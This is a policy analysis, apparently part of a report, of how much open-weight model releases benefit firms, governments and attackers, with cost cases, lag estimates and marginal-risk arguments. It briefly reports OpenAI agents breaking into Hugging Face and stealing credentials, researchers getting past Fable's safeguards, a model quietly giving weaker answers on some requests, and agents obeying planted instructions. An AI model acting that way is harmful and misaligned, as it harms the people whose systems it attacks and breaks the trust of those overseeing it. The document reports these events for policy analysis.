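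| Coinbase | AI spending halved while token use rose | Also made each developer's usage visible |

Such claims can become exaggerated as people repeat them. Gergely writes that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56%, but the executive he quotes said only that the cost of some advanced tasks had fallen by up to 56%.

How much a firm saves by switching to an open model also depends on which closed model it would otherwise have used. In Uber's tests of automated code review, the most expensive open model cost $0.30 per review, while closed models cost from $0.50 to $2.50. Switching to that open model saves 88% compared with the most expensive closed model, but 40% compared with the cheapest. Gergely also places GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, in the same price range as DeepSeek's models, so a firm that moves from Claude Opus 5 to an open model could have made much of the saving by moving to Luna.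 The uplift is the difference in cost between the open model and the cheapest closed model that is good enough. It shrinks as closed providers cut their prices, which they may do partly because of competition from open models.

Quality also limits the savings. For *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research centre imec gave 64 real coding tasks to models on various kinds of hardware. A frontier model solved 40. A smaller open model that fits on one GPU solved about a third, and the largest open model matched the frontier model but needed a server with eight B200s. A firm that can afford only one GPU therefore gets a much worse assistant unless it pays a host for the large model. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) also describes companies for which the Chinese models were not yet good enough.

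### Products built on open weights

Some firms use open weights to make something they could not have bought. Pinterest's chief executive, William Ready, says its assistant performs better on an open model than on closed ones because the company trained the open model further on its own data. Some closed providers sell a form of fine-tuning, but the customer has to send them the data and cannot keep the resulting model. The counterfactual gain is a better product as well as a cheaper one, though the evidence is a statement to investors, and Pinterest has not published the comparison.

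In other cases, the uplift is closer to a cost saving. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model very good, fast and cheap, according to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. He also said that OpenAI's tools for connecting ChatGPT to other software were not ready for Airbnb's needs. That obstacle was temporary, and Airbnb could have built its agent on a closed model from another provider.

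Revolut's fraud investigators began with closed models because they expected them to be better at complex risk assessment. They turned to open models when rising use squeezed margins, according to *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, published by Nebius, which sells the hosting service they used. DeepSeek R1 could not take in enough text at once, and the hosted Kimi K2 hit usage limits under load, so the team had to look further. Open models made it affordable to expand a product that already worked on closed ones.

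Cursor is the closest example of a firm that built a new product on open weights. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model, without naming the base model. After a user noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's internal name, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the compute for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

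If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot used on the base. A firm with that budget is much closer to a compute-rich actor than Airbnb is. Cursor might have been able to train a base model itself, but it would have had to hire people who knew how and wait for the result. The open weights saved it that time and let it sell its own model instead of only reselling other companies' models. Having its own model became more valuable when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor.

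### How many firms use open models

Download counts suggest that use is widespread. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese developers' open models accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year and American ones for just under 16%, the first time China had led. But automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company that serves thousands of employees may download a model once. A download also doesn't show whether anyone built a product with the model.

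Open models can be popular among developers on Hugging Face and still see little use in large firms. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, used a business survey to estimate that open models' share of large companies' AI use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. That estimate is probably too low now, because it predates the switches to open models at Revolut and Coinbase.

WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many American users access Chinese models through paid hosts such as Featherless and OpenRouter to keep their data in the United States. These users benefit from the low price but lack the control they would have if they ran the weights themselves.

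### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a test of how much it matters that nobody can withdraw open weights. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, which led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 9:59 that evening, requests to both models returned errors, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

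The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day (see also Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Customers had lost access to the model for 19 days without warning.

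A government can therefore withdraw a hosted model from every customer within hours. Customers lost little in this case, because they had used Fable for only three days, every other Claude model kept working, and Anthropic moved new sessions to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model. Digitalic's claim that firms dependent on Anthropic came to a standstill can be true only of work that Opus 4.8 could not do. The suspension also did not cause Revolut's switch, which the bank had made two months earlier to save money.

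The value of open weights as insurance depends on how likely a withdrawal is and on what the firm would have left. If *p* is the probability of losing the hosted model, R the open-weight model and L the best hosted model that remains, the expected gain is

p × max(0, V_a(R) − V_a(L))

In June 2026 the second factor was close to zero for most firms. GLM-5.2 came out in the middle of that month, and press reports rated it on par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). So a firm that ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers during the suspension was about as well off as one that accepted Anthropic's substitute.

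The second factor would be much larger if an order covered all of a company's models, or all American models. Splitting work between two American providers protects a firm if one of them fails, but protects it less against an order from the US government. Forlini notes that the Trump administration also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about the model's safeguards. For a foreign ministry or bank, estimating the probability of a broader order is a political judgement, and the 19 days in June are weak evidence about it.

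Providers can also change a service without withdrawing it. Fable returned with a new filter that Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. At launch, Anthropic had also made the model give weaker answers, without telling users, to requests classified as frontier language model development. It apologised within two days and made the restriction visible, but kept it. Downloaded weights stay the same until their owner changes them, which helps a firm that must show a regulator that its system still behaves as it did when tested.

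### Hugging Face's investigation

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a malicious dataset to run code on a server, stole credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face urgently needed a model to help its staff analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but could not get a closed one to do the work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

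The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers, reconstructed the attack and identified the stolen credentials. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left its systems. According to its disclosure, a separate monitoring system, which also uses language models, had already detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 analysed what the attackers had done. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* goes further and credits GLM-5.2 with containing the attack.

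The closed models were as good as GLM-5.2 or better, but their filters made them a poor alternative for Hugging Face (B_a in the uplift formula). Price was not the obstacle, since Hugging Face had money and engineers. A filter that blocks both defenders and fraudsters leaves both with something to gain from open weights.

However, a defender can often get permission where a fraudster cannot. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give approved security teams fuller access to their strongest cyber models. OpenAI (2026) says that it admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to investigate with a closed model, but it would have had to send the attackers' data and its own stolen credentials to an outside provider.

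Hugging Face could also have tried an older model. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to analyse attack code. Earlier open models, such as GLM-5.1, were also available. The uplift from having some capable open model was therefore large, but the uplift from GLM-5.2 in particular could have been small. Nobody has rerun the analysis on an older model to find out.

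Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. Delangue's business depends on open models, and the company's disclosure says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises security teams to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. A small firm without a suitable server would also need to arrange to rent one in advance.

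### National models built on foreign weights

The suspension of Fable also worried governments. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said it had affected customers in Britain and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. He pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. A national model requires more than chips, and several countries have saved most of the training cost by starting from another country's weights.

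AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023 and later built on open-weight models. By its own account, the original 7-billion-parameter version took 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs 22 days, or about 135,000 GPU-hours. For a later version, it continued training Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on regional text, which took 64 H100 GPUs about ten days, or 15,000 GPU-hours. The H100 is a faster chip, so the reduction in compute is smaller than the ninefold drop in hours, but it is still large. Gemma 2 had already been trained on far more text than AI Singapore could have processed. In November 2025 the programme released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

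Japanese developers also both adapt open-weight models and train their own from scratch. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme pays for part of the computing that companies use to train models. ABEJA, a Tokyo company in the programme, continued training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Japanese text and kept the Qwen name. Rakuten, which also received GENIAC support, released a model of about 700 billion parameters in March 2026 and described it only as drawing on the best of the open-source community. Developers found in its configuration file that Rakuten had reused DeepSeek-V3's architecture, though the file alone does not prove that the company started from DeepSeek's weights. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch.

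Sanctions bar Russian companies from buying advanced American chips, so they have more reason to economise on training. Yandex disclosed in 2025 that it had started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but trained the smaller Lite version from scratch. T-Bank also built its T-Pro model on Qwen2.5. Sber, the largest Russian bank, says it trained the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra itself, but the model's design closely follows DeepSeek-V3.

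| Model | Reused from abroad | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, later versions | Weights of Gemma, Llama or Qwen | Further training on regional languages |
| ABEJA's Qwen2.5 model | Weights | Further training on Japanese text |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Starting weights from Qwen2.5 | Further training |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Design similar to DeepSeek-V3 | All the weights |

The uplift from the release is greatest for the first three, whose developers skipped most of the initial training. For GigaChat, the published design saved Sber some research, but DeepSeek's technical paper could have done that without the weights. Sber still had to find the chips for a full training run. All four also need hardware to serve their users.

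A closed model would have been a poor alternative for much of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, and no provider lets a government continue pretraining the provider's best closed model on a national language. Singapore could have used a hosted model that already handles Malay or Thai well, so its users' gain depends on how much better SEA-LION is at those languages. Closed models keep improving at them, so that gain shrinks unless someone releases a better open-weight base model.

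### Does building on foreign weights create a new dependence?

Critics argue that a country that builds on Qwen or DeepSeek has only swapped an American supplier for a Chinese one. South Korea's government is funding companies to build a national model and has a rule against such dependence. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the competition. Naver had trained the language part of its model itself but had taken the vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the model can process, from Qwen. A government that wants its engineers to learn how to train a model from start to finish has reason to insist on such a rule, because engineers who always begin with someone else's weights never practise the hardest stage.

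For other purposes, the two kinds of dependence differ in what the supplier can take away. Anthropic could switch off Fable, but Alibaba cannot switch off the copy of Qwen3 inside SEA-LION. Alibaba can only stop publishing better models, and it already keeps some of its strongest ones closed. If it stopped releasing weights altogether, Singapore could keep using the version it has or move to another developer's weights, as it has done more than once. Each move requires repeating the additional training, which took days on 64 GPUs, so Singapore can afford to switch as long as some developer keeps releasing strong models.

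Running a Chinese model on one's own servers stops data from reaching China but does not remove flaws in the weights. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. The centre belongs to a government competing with China, but other laboratories can repeat tests of this kind because the weights are public. Those tests cannot easily rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Digitalic notes that users cannot verify the training of a model somebody else built. Further training on local data can change how the model speaks without removing a hidden behaviour.

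The legal position can also change. The United States put Z.AI on a trade blacklist in January 2025 over its alleged military ties. The listing restricts exports to the company and does not forbid others to use its published weights, but some American lawmakers want tighter limits on Chinese models. Revolut is more exposed to such limits than its claims of independence suggest, because CzechCrunch reports that its copy of GLM runs on dedicated chips in the United States, where the hardware's operator is subject to American orders. The bank would keep the weights and could move them to Europe, but it would need 56 GPUs there.

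The same is true of a state whose national model depends on imported Nvidia chips. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer end the service, but the state still depends on its chip supplier. That dependence matters little to a ministry that runs one model for its own staff, but a government that promises a service to the whole population needs a steady supply of chips.

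## How long the gain lasts before an equal model appears

If Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3, another developer would probably have published something as good before long. The uplift from a release therefore has a duration as well as a size. The duration depends on the replacement time, which is how long an equal model would otherwise have taken to appear. If the replacement time is three weeks, the release brings a capability forward by only three weeks, but if it is three years, a small group with no alternative can spend three years using a capability it would otherwise have lacked.

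### Adding up the gain over time

The accumulated gain combines size and duration. It is an actor's uplift added up over every month until an equal open model would have appeared. If B_a(t) is the actor's best alternative at time *t* and T is the replacement time, the accumulated gain is

G_a = ∫ max(0, V_a(R) − V_a(B_a(t))) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

One point of capability held for one month counts as one point-month.

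Suppose a release is 5 points above the public floor. Without the release, the floor would have risen at a steady rate and reached the same level after 4 months. A small group that relies entirely on the floor starts with a gain of 5 points, which shrinks steadily to zero over those 4 months. The group's total gain is the area of a triangle, half of 5 × 4, or 10 point-months.

A firm that already uses a model 3 points above the floor gains only 2 points, and the gain stays at that level for the 2.4 months the floor would have taken to reach the firm's existing model. That adds up to 4.8 point-months. After that, the rising floor would have become the firm's best alternative, so the gain falls to zero over the remaining 1.6 months and adds another 1.6 point-months, for a total of 6.4. A compute-rich actor whose own model is at least as good as the release gains nothing.

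| Actor | Best alternative on release day | Gain if T is 4 months | Gain if T is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | The floor | 10 | 30 |
| Firm | 3 points above the floor | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Compute-rich actor | 5 or more points above the floor | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the replacement time triples each actor's gain. This widens the gap between the actors at the top of the table and the compute-rich actor, whose gain stays at zero.

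In practice the floor rises in jumps. If it had stayed flat for 4 months and then jumped 5 points, the small group would have gained 20 point-months. Point-months also suit some uses better than others. A bank's saving on coding tools recurs every month and ends when an equal model would have appeared anyway. If a gang steals a hospital's records in the first week, the arrival of an equal model a month later does not undo the damage. For such attacks, it matters more whether the window is long enough to prepare and carry them out than how many point-months it contains.

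### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody can observe replacement time, because it depends on what would have happened without the release. Evaluators instead publish the lag, which is how long ago the best closed model was as capable as the best open model is today.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled scores. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the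 lag to six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

In July 2026 AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own copy of the same leading open model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives two newer measurements from the autumn.

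| Evaluator and date | Domain | Open model | Closed equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best on each day | Varies | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated corporate networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
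| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Several | Varies | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Varies | 6–7 months |

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the strongest closed models can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large cyber gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The longer lag that Epoch found in October suggests that the gap may have stopped narrowing, though the two organisations use different tests.

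Several of these lags are probably underestimates. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Z.AI claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software benchmark, which no developer could have trained on. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that some evaluators reach open models through outside hosts that may serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

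The time open models take to catch up also varies widely around the average. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open models took over a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable if the frontier has just jumped. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general capability, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The gap was even larger in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Moonshot AI released the model's weights.

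One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

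The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so they compared Kimi K3 with what a developer or an approved customer can use. They ran only part of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and called the results preliminary. For a hostile group that relies on open models, the comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further into the network. It increased the cyberattack capability available to the public, even though it was far behind the best closed models.

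### How quickly one open leader overtakes another

The lag is a poor guide to replacement time, because it compares an open model only with closed ones, not with models from other open developers. If only one company published weights, its models might trail the closed frontier by four months, but no other developer would release an open model to replace them. If ten companies published equally good models in the same week, each model would be replaced within a few days, even if all ten trailed the frontier by two years.

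The difference between two open developers' lags behind the closed frontier gives a rough estimate of how long the gain lasts. If the leading open developer trails by four months and its nearest open rival by six, the rival should match the leader's release about two months later. This assumes that both lags stay constant and that the rival publishes its weights.

Dated scores from Epoch AI allow a more direct check. The highest-scoring open model changed three times between December 2025 and April 2026.

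| Open leader | Developer | Released | Score | Days until a rival overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.AI | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 57 at most |

The last row ends with GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open model when Z.AI released it on 16 June. The true figure for that row may be lower, because DeepSeek published V4-Pro, which Epoch had not yet scored, four days after Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 then led for 41 days, at least on cyber tasks, until Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Over these eight months the lead lasted about seven weeks on average and passed to a different company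 each time.

The differences between these models are small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes GLM-5.1's score. A user who had GLM-5.1 may have gained almost nothing from Kimi K2.6.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the accumulated gain from a real release, Kimi K2.5. Without it, the best open model would have been DeepSeek-V3.2 and then, from 11 February, the slightly better GLM-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.6 to 1.8 points above them for 70 days, until GLM-5.1 appeared. An actor that relied entirely on open models and had the hardware to run Kimi K2.5 therefore gained just under 4 point-months.

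### Would someone else have released it anyway?

Developers who want to publish weights often argue that someone else would soon publish an equal model. Releases since December 2025 support this argument. The lead among open-weight models has passed between three companies, and each release had a close substitute within ten weeks. CAISI had already noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

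A company that can build an equal model may not publish its weights. In March 2026 Alibaba had a model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, that scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, higher than the best open model of the time. Alibaba sold access to it through an API instead of publishing the weights. Counting every developer that can build an equal model therefore overstates the number of likely replacements for an open release.

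Releases also encourage and enable further releases. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's open ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that the attention DeepSeek won in January 2025 showed Chinese start-ups that publishing weights attracts investors and staff. If Meta and DeepSeek had kept their models closed, some later releases might have come much later or not at all. The seven-week gap between leaders therefore probably understates how long an equal model would have taken to appear without the release, when rivals could not have learned from it or felt pressure to respond to it.

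ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that American restrictions on strong cyber models have moved the open frontier to Chinese laboratories without reducing attacks. The best open models of 2026 are Chinese, and American companies' decisions to keep their strongest models closed did not stop open models from improving. This is good evidence that one country's restraint has a limited effect while another country's companies keep publishing, but it does not show what would happen if those companies stopped too.

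The expected time until an equal model appears depends on whether rival developers decide independently. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of publishing an equal model in any given month. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the expected replacement time is about two months. With a single rival it would be five months. Now suppose all three answer to one government, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI do, and there is a 10% chance that it blocks such releases for two years. The expected replacement time then roughly doubles, to more than four months, although there is a 90% chance that no block occurs and the expected time remains about two months.

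### Will China keep allowing open releases?

Webster points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and so must have considered the risks acceptable. He says Beijing benefits in return because Chinese technology spreads into products around the world, start-ups find investors, cheap open models undercut expensive American services, and others can serve the users that companies short of chips cannot easily serve themselves. The Jamestown Foundation likewise describes the policy as a hedge against American bans on chip exports.

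Webster doubts that Beijing will turn against open models once dissidents can use them, though many observers expect it to. He argues that the state already monitors online platforms closely enough to trace any attempt to reach large numbers of people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger, but that open models were not yet good enough at hacking to prompt that reaction.

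Chinese officials began closed-door talks about foreign access to the most advanced models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would require a licence. The public may comment until 15 November, but companies already have to register exports of these technologies in advance. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list came with such an interim system.

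For large models, China's draft export controls cover core technology such as weights and source code. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would apply to models trained on "important data" that also either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. "Important data" means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) mentions a further threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training and presents the data rule and the technical thresholds as separate triggers, which would cover many more models.

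Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations, which is far below the computing limit. Alibaba announced in September that it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so size limits would cover more models over time.

China's draft AI export controls contain no general ban on open releases. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson says technology already in the public domain would be exempt and open-source exports could go ahead under automatic licences once registered. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*,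 columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

The time before an equal model replaces an ordinary release has probably not changed much, but it may become a lot longer for a model that is very good at hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft rules would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The ministry justified the rules by citing the risk that non-state actors could attack critical infrastructure. If officials apply them to open weights, a developer outside China cannot assume that a Chinese company would otherwise have published an equally strong hacking model. The argument that someone else would have released one is then weakest for the models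 that would help hostile groups most.

Even a complete ban on open-weight releases would not lower the level of capability available to the public, because users would keep the copies they have. That level would rise more slowly until developers elsewhere caught up.

### Small steps and the total

Open-weight releases show the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which small gains add up to a large one. The three changes of open leader between December 2025 and April 2026 each raised the top open-model score on Epoch's capability index by about 1.7 points. Llama 2's largest version, one of the best open models of July 2023, scored 113.1. Less than three years later, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a gain of 38.5 points and more than four times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure danger, but a developer that assesses each release's risk relative to the previous one faces the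 same pattern.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, separates a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The biology trials that compared people using models with people using only the internet had a pre-AI baseline, or something close to it. OpenAI used a post-AI baseline when it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

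Let r₀ be the risk without modern AI and rₙ the risk after the *n*th release. On a post-AI baseline, the *n*th release adds rₙ − rₙ₋₁. The steps up to that release sum to rₙ − r₀, the total increase on a pre-AI baseline. If a rule limits only the size of each step, a developer can comply by splitting one large step into several small ones. More developers also means more steps in the same time.

The post-AI baseline is still the right one for measuring the effect of a single release. Someone who already runs GLM-5.1 gains less than 2 points from Kimi K2.6, so it would be wrong to attribute all 38.5 points to Kimi K2.6. But a small gain from one release is not evidence that the total gain is acceptable.

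### Clauses about competitors

Some developers use the post-AI baseline in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

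| Company | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards if that did not meaningfully raise overall risk, while staying more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | Could relax security if public models were about as capable and less well protected |
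| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considered uplift beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the clauses still show how an open release can affect actors who never download the model. A closed developer may loosen its own safeguards in response, reasoning that anyone determined to misuse a model could now use the open one.

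Williams and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold for a developer to relax its safeguards in response to a less protected model without raising the risk of misuse. Hostile users would have to know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Switching from a closed model to an open one can be hard because of the hardware needed to run the open model. A fraudster with no server and no trustworthy host may get little from Kimi K3, but would get a lot from a hosted closed model whose developer had relaxed its filters because Kimi K3 existed. The developer's assessment that relaxing the filters added no risk would be correct for a well-equipped criminal but wrong for the fraudster.

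A company would also have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards accurately, which Williams and colleagues think is very difficult. An open-weight model is easier to judge because anyone can test it. Williams and colleagues also warn that a single company with weak safeguards could set the standard for the whole industry.

Meta's wording oddly implies that if two equal models could each help someone cause a catastrophe, neither counts as critical, because the catastrophe would still occur if only one of them existed.

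### Does marginal risk excuse everyone?

Critics of marginal risk object that it gives every developer an excuse. Suppose companies A, B and C each plan to publish an equally dangerous model, B two months after A and C a month after B. A can truthfully say that its release only brings the danger forward by two months, and B and C can truthfully say that theirs add nothing because an equal model is already public. In the worked example, where the release is 5 points above an evenly rising floor, A's release would give the small group 5 point-months. But if all three companies held back and the floor took 12 months to reach that level, the small group would lose 30 point-months, six times the gain that the companies admit to.

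Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the excuse for the same reason when they wrote about publishing research. Courts in some countries have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own negligence made no difference, but some courts would still hold every mine liable.

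The best reply is that marginal risk measures what one decision changes, not how much total risk is acceptable. If only A holds back, B publishes two months later, and A has given up the benefits of its release for that short delay. A needs the marginal figure to see this. The objection is right about what the figure leaves out, but ignoring it would not give A any more power over B and C. A limit on total risk has to bind all three companies, which is why Anthropic's clause included a promise to ask for regulation.

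The ICML paper's recommendations fit this division of labour. It recommends that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer can do all of this without claiming that its release is irreplaceable. The preparation has to come early for open weights, because A, B and C cannot take back what they have published.

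The reply is weaker where no one can set a limit. No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers, and Beijing's draft rules protect Chinese interests first. A developer in that situation can still estimate its marginal effect honestly by using a realistic replacement time for its particular model, not the average for all open models. It should also count how its release affects what rivals publish next and whether closed developers might loosen their safeguards in response.

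## Weighing the classes in one release decision

After estimating each actor's uplift and how long it would last, a developer still has to decide whether to publish. The benefits and harms go to different people, in very different numbers. One way to compare them is to assign a value to each class of actor and add up the values.

### Adding up the classes

For a class *c* that uses the release for a particular purpose, the total is

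W_c = N_c × p_c × U_c × D_c × v_c

For a class c of actors and a given purpose, N_c is the number of actors in the class, and p_c is the chance that one of them uses the model for that purpose. U_c is the average uplift in points, D_c is the number of months it lasts, and v_c is the dollar value of one extra point held for one month, which is negative for a harmful purpose. The release does more good than harm if the sum of N_c × p_c × U_c × D_c × v_c over all classes is above zero.

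The inputs below are invented. They describe a release that another developer would have matched two months later.

| Class and purpose | Actors | Chance of use | Uplift | Months | Value per point-month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-rich developers, products | 10 | 100% | 0 | 2 | $1 million | $0 |
| Firms, software and services | 20,000 | 10% | 3 | 2 | $5,000 | +$60 million |
| Small groups, research and defence | 200,000 | 5% | 4 | 2 | $250 | +$20 million |
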